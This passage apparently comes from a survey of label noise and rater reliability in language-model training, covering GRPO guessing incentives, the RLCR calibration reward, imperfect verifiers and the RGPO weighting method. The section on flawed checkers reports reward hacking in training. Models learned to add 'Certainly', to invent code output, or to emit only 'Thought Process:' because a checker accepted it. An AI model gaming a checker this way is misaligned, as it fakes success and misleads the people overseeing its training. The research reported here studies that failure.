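KTO has some protection against wrong labels. The curve σ is almost flat at its ends, so a good label on an answer with β(r − z₀) = −5 has about 1/38 of the influence it would have at 0. Training therefore largely ignores a label that strongly contradicts what the model has learned. This helps if the label is a mistake, but it also suppresses rare and difficult examples, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge. The flat ends do not reduce the influence of a good label on a flattering answer that the model is already fairly likely to produce.

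In experiments on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO (direct preference optimisation), a popular method that learns from pairs of answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5% and one trained with DPO scored 40.0%. A model trained with KTO on only one answer from each pair still scored 50.0%. This is strong evidence that good training doesn't require pairs. However, the data came from existing preference datasets, so the experiments didn't test how results are affected by which users choose to click.

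### Why pass-or-fail rewards favour guessing

For questions with a definite answer, developers can avoid relying on users' tastes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rather than a person labels each answer. The program compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Some of these programs are themselves language models.

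A common training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model answer each question several times and calculates an advantage for each attempt:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, guessing correctly once, guessing wrongly six times and saying "I don't know" once. The lucky guess gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a carefully reasoned correct answer would have got. The other seven attempts get −0.38 each, including the honest "I don't know", because it earns the same reward of 0 as a wrong answer. Training then makes guessing more likely and admitting doubt less likely. If none of the guesses is correct, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

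Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that stated doubt counts. In their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (q − z)²

The second term is the Brier score from the previous section. The last two columns below give the average reward for a model that is right 30% or 90% of the time.

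| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Average, right 30% | Average, right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 | 0.80 |

In both cases, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then the square of that chance, so it also gains from choosing the answer most likely to be correct. The researchers prove both properties and show that not every calibration score would work. With a logarithmic score, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.31 when it stated 30%, and could do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

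RLCR still rewards guessing, because the average reward is the square of the chance of being correct, which is never negative. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.01 on average, while declining to answer earns 0 at best. A model therefore does better by giving an answer and stating low confidence than by withholding the answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be uncertain. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

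| | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The errors in the second row are what a model would get if it claimed 100% confidence every time. RLCR almost eliminated the error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks it halved the error, but the error remained large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

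Some of the improvement can be achieved without changing the reward. A separate model, trained to predict whether the pass-or-fail model's answers were right, reached a calibration error of 0.07 on the training task. However, this required a second large model, and its error on the other tasks was 0.24, worse than RLCR's. Asking the pass-or-fail model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

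RLCR also depends on the checker being right. If a checker wrongly rejects 20% of correct answers, a model that is certain of its answer gets the highest reward by reporting 80% confidence. The model therefore learns to report the probability that the checker will accept the answer.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automated checking. Programs that compare mathematical answers with a reference answer rarely accept a wrong one, but they often reject a right one in an unexpected format, such as "0.5" for "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Tests for code tend to accept wrong solutions instead. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an attacker could find a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

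Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine both kinds of error in one number:

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. With the same error rate in both directions, it equals 2C − 1. Rates from Gupta and Joshi give these values:

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
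|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching program | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Reward model for mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The first two rows come from the same set of problems and the third from different data.

If errors are random, the mathematical model by Rad and colleagues predicts that the sign of J determines whether the language model improves. When J is above 0, the share of wrong answers eventually falls to zero, and noise only slows learning. At 0 there is no systematic change, and below 0 the language model gets worse. Their experiments with Python problems showed the same three patterns. Advise could use a rater with C = 0.2 by reversing the labels, but ordinary GRPO has no estimate of C, so it would train the language model toward wrong answers.

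The delay can be severe late in training. According to the same model, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps, if the checker never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth takes about three times as many steps in the first case and ten times as many in the second. With a fixed training budget, the delay lowers final accuracy. In the experiments at J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without noise.

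Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and reversed the test results of every attempt in a random share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one point of the score from training without noise, and at 30% it was two points lower. The title overstates the evidence, since the interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points and the evaluation used only 90 problems. Reversing results for individual attempts did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, in two runs.

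The researchers also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, in one run each. The researchers drew new artificial noise each time, but a judge can make the same mistake on every attempt, and the model in training can learn to cause it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such repeatable mistakes on arithmetic problems. Random errors and false rejections mostly delayed learning. When one checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. False acceptances were more dangerous. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. When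 the word was "python", the model began to write code and make up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less damage than one that accepted errors in only one direction, although the second made fewer mistakes at first. Similar failures occur with real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a judge approved responses that merely sounded like the start of an argument, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

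Some apparent successes with bad labels have other explanations. Random rewards, for which J is 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families mostly did not show this gain, possibly because the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen could complete more than half of the problems. This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model.

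Modelling the checker's reliability recovers part of the loss. One method sends about a tenth of a checking program's rejections to a small language model to estimate how often the program rejects right answers, then adjusts the training to compensate. This raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% with artificial errors that depended on the answer's format, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. The method failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the method against wrong answers that a model can learn to get accepted.

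Egashira and colleagues occasionally used a correct checker instead. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct answers.

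## Weighting preference data by rater reliability: the RGPO method

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so estimating how many preference labels are wrong requires some other standard. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used a committee of eight reward models that had scored well on RewardBench to check Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset in which people chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two answers. In 7.1% of the pairs, none of the eight models scored the human-chosen answer higher, and in another 18.7% only one to three did. Together, these pairs make up more than a quarter of the dataset and 39% of the part about harmlessness.

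### What a committee of models can establish

The committee measures agreement with reward models, not correctness. But if a label is correct and each model independently picks the wrong answer a quarter of the time, all eight do so in only about one case in 65,000, so independent errors can't explain the 7.1%. Either those labels are wrong or the models share a mistake, which is possible because such models often learn from similar data.

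To find out which, Yeh and colleagues had three people reread 160 pairs, 40 from each level of agreement, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Where no model had agreed with the original label and at least two of the three readers also disagreed with it, the label was a clear mistake in 64% of pairs. In one such pair, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the rater had preferred an answer that suggested board games again. Judging from this small sample, clear mistakes in this group would make up at most about 4.5% of the dataset.

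The researchers traced 94% of the disagreement among the three readers to subjective questions, different criteria or different standards, and only 2% to mislabelling. So the 25% figure includes a smaller number of errors and many pairs with no clear winner.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how much each label in Anthropic-HH worsened a reward model's predictions on a small trusted set. People reread 100 of the labels that this method flagged and judged 47 of them wrong, so automatically reversing every flagged label would have been wrong about as often as right.

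Yeh's group used its findings to clean the data, reversing the labels that no model supported and removing the harmlessness pairs with low agreement. With GPT-4o as the judge, a language model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons with one trained on the original data. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own version of the test set, and labels cleaned by a committee of models are probably easier for another model to predict.

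### An error table for each rater

When several people have judged the same pair, a program can compare the raters with each other, without an outside committee. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method for this called RGPO (Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization). RGPO estimates how accurate each rater is, uses these estimates to infer the true preference for each pair, and then gives more weight in training the language model to pairs where reliable raters agree.

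The first half of the method dates from 1979, when the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) calls it the classical model for this problem. Each rater has a table that lists how often they give each response for each possible truth. Here is one for an invented rater:

| True preference | Chooses A | Calls it a tie | Chooses B |
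|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Tie | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| B is better | 15% | 25% | 60% |

Advise describes a rater with a single number, C. The table can also represent a rater who avoids committing, through high values in the middle column, or one who favours whichever answer comes first.

The program doesn't know the true preferences or the tables, so it alternates between them:

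1. Start with a rough probability for each possible truth in each pair, such as its share of the votes.
2. Fill in every rater's table, splitting each response between the rows in proportion to these probabilities.
3. Average the probabilities over all pairs to get the base rate of each outcome.
4. Recalculate the probabilities for each pair from the base rates and the new tables.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle.
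6. Label each pair with its most probable outcome, and drop the pairs labelled as ties.

In step 4, the probability that the truth is t is proportional to

π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

where π(t) is the base rate and Cⱼ(t, yⱼ) is the chance that rater j gives response yⱼ when the truth is t. The loop resembles the one that Erskine's group used to estimate C during training, except that no reward from a game helps to settle what is true. The procedure always improves the fit, but it can stop at a solution that is only locally the best. Starting from the votes steers it towards solutions in which most raters are right.

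### Three raters outvoted by two

Suppose there are only two options, both equally common. Three raters choose A and two choose B, and the tables show that the first three are right 50% of the time and the other two 70%. The three votes for A are coin tosses, equally likely whichever answer is better, so they cancel out of the formula. The probability that B is better is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84

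A majority vote would have chosen A. A model that assigned all five raters their average accuracy of 58% would also have chosen A, with a 0.58 probability that A was the better answer.

It is hard to learn which raters are good. Two people who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 58% of pairs. If either one guesses, they agree on 50%. Detecting that eight-point difference takes many shared pairs. MultiPref, one of the two datasets Huang and colleagues used, has 41,844 judgements from 227 raters, or about 184 each, and each table has six numbers to estimate.

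They found that the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref came mainly from people who had judged very few pairs. A score of 0.3 for such a person mostly reflects a lack of data. The published formulas don't pull such estimates towards the average.

### From reliability to a training weight

For the second half of the method, RGPO reduces each table to one reliability score, the average of the three entries on its diagonal. The invented rater's score is (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.6. A rater who guessed evenly among the three responses would score 0.33.

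The average loses most of the information in the table. A rater who is right 90% of the time when one answer is better, but never calls anything a tie, also scores 0.6. That rater is much better than the invented one at picking the better answer, which is the only skill that matters here because RGPO drops ties before training.

The program then calculates how far the raters agree on each pair. It leaves out votes for a tie, weights the other votes by their raters' reliability and works out the share p for A. The agreement score is

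s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 when everyone chose the same answer and 0 for an even split. This is the same formula as the information in one label from a rater with consistency p. The training weight is

w = ½ (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 and λ controls how strongly the weights differ. For five equally reliable raters, the weights are:

| Votes | Agreement s | Weight, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 3 |
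|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 5–0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Huang and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments. No weight can fall below 0.5, so a 3–2 split still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous vote, though they described the weight on contentious pairs as minimal.

The two halves of the method can also contradict each other. In the earlier example, the first half gives a probability of 0.84 that B is better. In the second half, each coin-tossing rater still has a weight of 0.5, against 0.7 for each good one, so A gets 52% of the weighted vote. The program would train the model to prefer B while treating the pair as almost evenly split. A rater whose vote carries no information should have no weight, and using a simple proportion as the weight can't achieve that.

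RGPO finally multiplies the training loss for each pair by its weight. With DPO, the loss becomes

−w ln σ(τ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

Here r is the same log ratio as in KTO, and τ is a constant. With a lower weight, training widens the gap for a disputed pair more slowly, but the gap still has no finite target, as it would with a soft label.

### What changed in the experiments

Huang and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MultiPref and on the version of HelpSteer2 that keeps the raters' disagreements. In MultiPref, two of the four people who judged each pair had a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were crowdworkers, according to the appendix to *ResponseRank* by Kaufmann and colleagues. The raters' reliability scores averaged 0.646, and most were between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the experts scored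 higher, which would have been an easy check on whether the scores measure competence.

Ties made up 29% of the pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 under the estimated labels, compared with 12% in each dataset under a vote that counts every rater equally. RGPO therefore trained on 19% fewer MultiPref pairs, which accounts for the 19% reduction in training time that the researchers list as a benefit.

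Two benchmarks measured the results. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and Arena-Hard has 500 difficult ones. In both, an AI judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. These are the results for Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
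|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, no weights | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Equal votes, unconfident judgements removed | 38.67% | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| Weights without estimated labels | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Estimated labels without weights | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Full RGPO | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.60% |

The estimated labels, the part of the method that dates from 1979, account for about 70% of the gain in the length-controlled win rate. Adding the weights to these labels raises the win rate by another 0.8 points, but the weights have almost no effect on their own.

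It is less clear whether the labels helped because they were more accurate or because RGPO dropped more close calls. To test this, the researchers removed the judgements that MultiPref's raters had marked as unconfident or as guesses (second row). But these were only 4% of the judgements, while RGPO removed 19% of the pairs. Removing the 19% of pairs with the closest votes would have been a better comparison.

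### How far to discount a disputed pair

The experiments with different weights don't support strongly discounting disputed pairs. When the researchers used s as the weight, a 3–2 split counted for 0.03 and a unanimous vote for 1. Even with the estimated labels, the length-controlled win rate was 35.54%, no better than ordinary DPO. The researchers suggest that the low weights made training too weak. But when they shifted the weights to average 1, the win rate was still only 36.36%. So the low average can't be the whole explanation, and disputed pairs may contain useful information that strong discounting loses.

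The results for λ are harder to interpret. The length-controlled win rate rose from 36.07% at λ = 0.5 to 38.30% at 1, fell to 36.40% at 2.5, and reached its highest value, 39.08%, at 3, where the weights barely differ. This three-point spread is slightly larger than RGPO's gain over DPO. Chance differences between training runs could produce this pattern, and the paper lists only one random seed, so its significance tests may not account for those differences.

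### Where RGPO helped least

The full set of results covers two language models, two datasets, three training methods and three measures, or 36 comparisons. RGPO improved 32 of them, 15 significantly. The other four all involved Qwen:

| Dataset and training method | Measure | Without RGPO | With RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | Arena-Hard | 78.20% | 77.10% |
| MultiPref, IPO | Arena-Hard | 81.30% | 80.90% |
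| HelpSteer2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.31% | 39.83% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.60% | 40.04% |

These losses are small enough to be due to chance. The largest gains came with SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the comparison with the original model. Training Llama on HelpSteer2 with SimPO cut its Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. RGPO raised the score to 26.1%, which is still lower than before training.

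IPO, another method related to DPO, aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. It gained little from RGPO, at most 1.3 points in the length-controlled win rate. Yet IPO with equal votes and no weights beat DPO with RGPO on this measure for both language models and both datasets, so the choice of training method mattered more here than the treatment of the raters. One possible reason is that limiting the gap already prevents much of the overconfidence that disputed labels cause.

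Both language models are small by current standards, and the researchers trained only a limited set of added parameters. They acknowledge that the effect on larger models is unknown. No people compared the finished models' answers, so the gains depend on how the AI judges compared them.

### Six raters who were about a thousand people

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues grouped judgements by their position in the list. They treated all the first-listed judgements as coming from one rater, all the second-listed judgements as coming from another, and so on. This produced six "raters" with reliability scores between 0.479 and 0.699.

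Wang, Dong and colleagues report in *HelpSteer2* that around 1,000 people rated the data. Three people rated each answer, and two more rated it only if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. If the list of ratings keeps this order, the fourth and fifth positions contain ratings only of disputed answers, so their statistics would differ from those of the first three even if everyone were equally careful.

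This weakens the evidence for the substitute. Huang and colleagues point out that the positions differ systematically, for example with larger differences between the two answers' scores in the fourth and fifth. But the recruitment rule alone could produce this pattern. Real identities would not have helped much either, because the average person judged only about 40 pairs.

The same problem can affect datasets with known raters. Huang and colleagues write that their scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons, but an error table has no term for the item. *OpinionRank* (2021) points out that Dawid and Skene modelled only the raters' expertise, and that Whitehill's group was the first to add difficulty. RGPO can call an ambiguous pair a tie, which helps a little, but a specialist who gets the hardest questions will still look less reliable than a beginner who gets the easy ones.

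RGPO also assumes that every pair has one true preference. *Diverging Preferences* examined disagreements in the same two datasets and found that more than 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. In MultiPref, length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements and errors in 14%. Dropping such a pair as a tie is reasonable, but a rater who consistently prefers short answers in a group that mostly prefers long ones also gets a lower reliability score, so their votes count for less on questions of fact.

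### The rationality coefficient β

Another way to model reliability is to change the Bradley–Terry formula itself, by multiplying the gap between the two scores by a rationality coefficient β:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the higher-scored answer more often. When the scores differ by 1, the probability of choosing the higher-scored answer is 55% for β = 0.2, 73% for β = 1 and 99% for β = 5. The ordinary formula sets β to 1 for every rater.

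*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) contrasts this with the other common choice, a fixed probability that a rater's answer is reversed. The two models can give the same accuracy on close calls. With a gap of 1, a rater with β = 0.57 chooses the better answer 64% of the time, and so does a rater with β = 1 whose answers are reversed 20% of the time. With a gap of 5, the first rater is right 95% of the time and the second 80%.

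### Why one rater's choices can't determine β

The formula contains β and the reward gap only as a product. If a rater chooses A over B 73% of the time, the product is 1. That fits β = 1 with a gap of 1, β = 0.5 with a gap of 2, or β = 2 with a gap of 0.5. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so β is not identifiable. Asking the same rater more questions makes the estimate of the product more precise but doesn't separate β from the gap.

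Adding a second rater partly helps. If the second rater chooses A over B 88% of the time, the product of their β and the reward gap is 2. Since both raters judged the same pair, the second rater's β must be twice the first's. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) proves more generally that choices determine each rater's β up to a scale set by the reward gap, so raters can be compared if they judge the same pair. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses this kind of model to learn the rewards and each crowdworker's competence together.

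Finding the actual value of β requires a known reward gap between the options. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), people would first give feedback on a reward function that the researchers had chosen. If the gap is 2 and a person picks the better option 73% of the time, their β is 0.5. The researchers say they chose this calibration step for simplicity, not practicality. It also assumes that people are as careful and competent in the real task as in the calibration.

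The missing scale does little harm for a single rater with a constant β, because the order of the answers stays the same. It matters more when β varies between items.

### When reliability depends on the item

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, proposed adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how likely a rater's choice is to match their true preference. They worried that reward models give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual accuracy, because raters often can't check the facts. In their tests, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

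In this invented example, β is low where raters notice little of the difference, as in Xing's model. Dividing the unadjusted gap by β gives the adjusted gap.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Raters choosing the better one | Gap if β = 1 | Assumed β | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear layout | Cluttered layout | 73% | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Correct | Subtly wrong | 55% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
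| Correct | Wrong but persuasive | 45% | −0.2 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

If β is 1 throughout, layout seems five times as important as accuracy. If β is 0.1 for the subtle error, accuracy seems twice as important as layout. RGPO would treat the 55% split as a near-tie and discard or discount it, whereas under this model the split reflects a large difference that raters barely detected.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed β. A value of 0.2 would halve the adjusted gap in the second row. Votes can't determine β, even with many raters, because when each pair has its own β, the votes again depend only on the product of β and the gap. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier work estimated difficulty from signals such as the time a rater spent or from a model's prediction. Either can be wrong. For example, a rater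 may spend a long time on a question because it is hard or because the rater is careful.

The third row shows a more basic limit. A positive β can describe raters who notice too little, but not raters whom an answer misleads. When a wrong answer misleads most raters into choosing it, a low β makes the result worse, because it treats their choice as a weak sign of a large difference in that answer's favor.

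### Setting β for each judgement

Horter and colleagues tried to handle misleading questions by letting β depend on the choice as well as the question. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of D at which β is 0.5 and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Someone who avoids the trap in a misleading question therefore keeps their full influence, while an adjustment based only on the question would discount them along with everyone else.

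One test used questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, or relying too much on the first piece of information received. Simulated raters chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. On the larger dataset, the language model Mistral-7B chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. Training with a fixed or random β reduced this to under 2%, while training with the judge's β raised it to 67.6%.

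The fixed versions failed because, as in the third row of the example, no positive constant can put the correct answer ahead when biased labels outnumber correct ones three to one. Weighting by the judge can put it ahead if the correct choices get enough extra weight, but the judge then largely determines which answer wins. Among 29 types of bias, results improved by over 80 points compared with a fixed β on the 21 that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy. They improved by at most one point on the four where its accuracy was below 55%.

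Horter and colleagues also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge's verdicts were backwards, so that they could reverse them. The experiment had an advantage over ordinary preference data because every question had a correct or least biased answer and the researchers knew which bias to expect.

Other methods also use information from the language model being trained. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates label reliability during training, so the model's ranking of the two answers helps determine which labels count as reliable. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) lets the probability that a label is reversed depend on the pair. RGPO estimates reliability from the votes alone, without the text, so the model's biases don't affect its estimates, but it can't detect an error that most raters share.

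## Disagreement among psychiatrists and other data that a reliability score misreads

RGPO gives less weight to raters who often disagree with the others, which makes sense if those raters are making mistakes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined whether mistakes explain disagreement among experts. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and heavy drinking. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the answers, and the raters didn't know which model wrote which. After a 90-minute session with practice ratings, they scored every answer on eight scales from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

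### How far the psychiatrists agreed

The study's main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

An ICC of 1 means that the raters gave identical scores, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. Differences in strictness lower the ICC. If one rater scores three answers 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 1, 2 and 3, they agree completely on the order, but the ICC is 0.33.

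| Scale | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
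| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 0.53 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

A low ICC can also mean that the answers hardly differed. On the two harm scales, most scores were near the top, so even small disagreements between raters made up much of the variation. But on boundaries, the raters disagreed widely.

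Krippendorff's α for boundaries was −0.20, worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one rater scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But α also falls when some raters are stricter than others. If one rater always gave 4 and another always gave 2, α would be about −1. The ICC for boundaries is slightly above zero, so on average the raters had a very weak tendency to rank the answers in the same order.

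The psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more on dangerous topics. The average distance between a score and the mean of the three raters was 0.60 for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.02 to 0.26. According to the paper's abstract, suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but its table shows slightly more for hallucinations. On boundaries, the average distance was 0.92 for GPT-5's answers and 0.76 for Grok-4's, so a rater's apparent reliability would depend partly on which chatbot's answers they scored.

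### Three standards for a good answer

In interviews afterwards, rater A described first asking whether an answer could hurt someone. This rater passed most answers that avoided harm. Rater B cared most about whether the person would seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Rater C stressed cultural background and how little a chatbot knows about a user's situation.

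These views explain the gap on boundaries. C gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and rated 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A gave a high score if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging A's 4 with C's 2 gives 3, which the scoring guide defines as a partial disclaimer with slightly too much direction, though neither rater had judged the answer that way.

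Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped, because agreement would require one expert to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. The scoring guide may also have contributed to the disagreement. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a referral when needed, while a 2 means no disclaimer and advice that oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer with a referral but no disclaimer fits neither score. With two separate questions, A and C might have agreed on what each answer contained and disagreed only on how much it mattered.

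In the scoring guide for the harm scales, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. But the paper describes C as the rater who saw the most potential harm, because C's harm scores were the highest. The scores alone can't show whether C found the answers safer than the others did, which would be a difference of judgement, or used the scale backwards, which would be a mistake.

### When a minority looks unreliable

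Methods that estimate reliability from votes assume that each item has one true label. Suppose ten raters judge whether 100 answers set proper boundaries. Seven accept a referral to a professional as enough, and three also require a statement that the answer comes from an AI. All ten apply their standards correctly, and the two standards give the same verdict on 60 answers and opposite verdicts on 40.

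A program that infers the truth from the votes will always return the answer the seven gave. The table compares both groups with careless raters who match the inferred truth 60% of the time and make independent errors.

| Rater | Estimated accuracy | Repeats own label | Agrees with another rater of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the seven | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One of the three | 60% | 100% | 100% |
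| Careless rater | 60% | 52% | 52% |

The strict raters get the same score as the careless ones. With seven strict raters and three lenient ones, the lenient raters would score 60% instead, even though nobody had changed their mind.

In the Bayesian formula, a rater with accuracy c has a weight of ln(c / (1 − c)), which is 4.6 at 99% accuracy and 0.4 at 60%. If the program caps the majority's accuracy at 99%, the three strict raters' share of the total weight falls from 30% to under 4%.

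*NUTMEG* (2025) makes the same objection to existing models of rater competence, which treat consensus as correct and so risk discarding valid minority views. Recent training methods carry this risk too. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of MultiPref's 227 raters and gave less weight to a group it calls noisy, but a low estimate doesn't show whether a rater was careless or had unusual taste. *RA-DPO* (2026), a method for detecting sexism, trains towards the majority's label and counts posts twice if at least five-sixths of the raters agreed. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), each comparison has a reliability between 0 and 1, and a value below one half reverses the label, so the program would train on the opposite of a dissenting rater's choice if that choice scored below one half.

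### Hidden context and a distribution of scores

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of the users are high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students.

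Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from this information and 20% gain 10. On average it is worth +1.2 points, but only 20% of users prefer to see it, so Bradley–Terry training gives it a score 1.39 below the alternative. If the 20% gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4, but users would make the same choices. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

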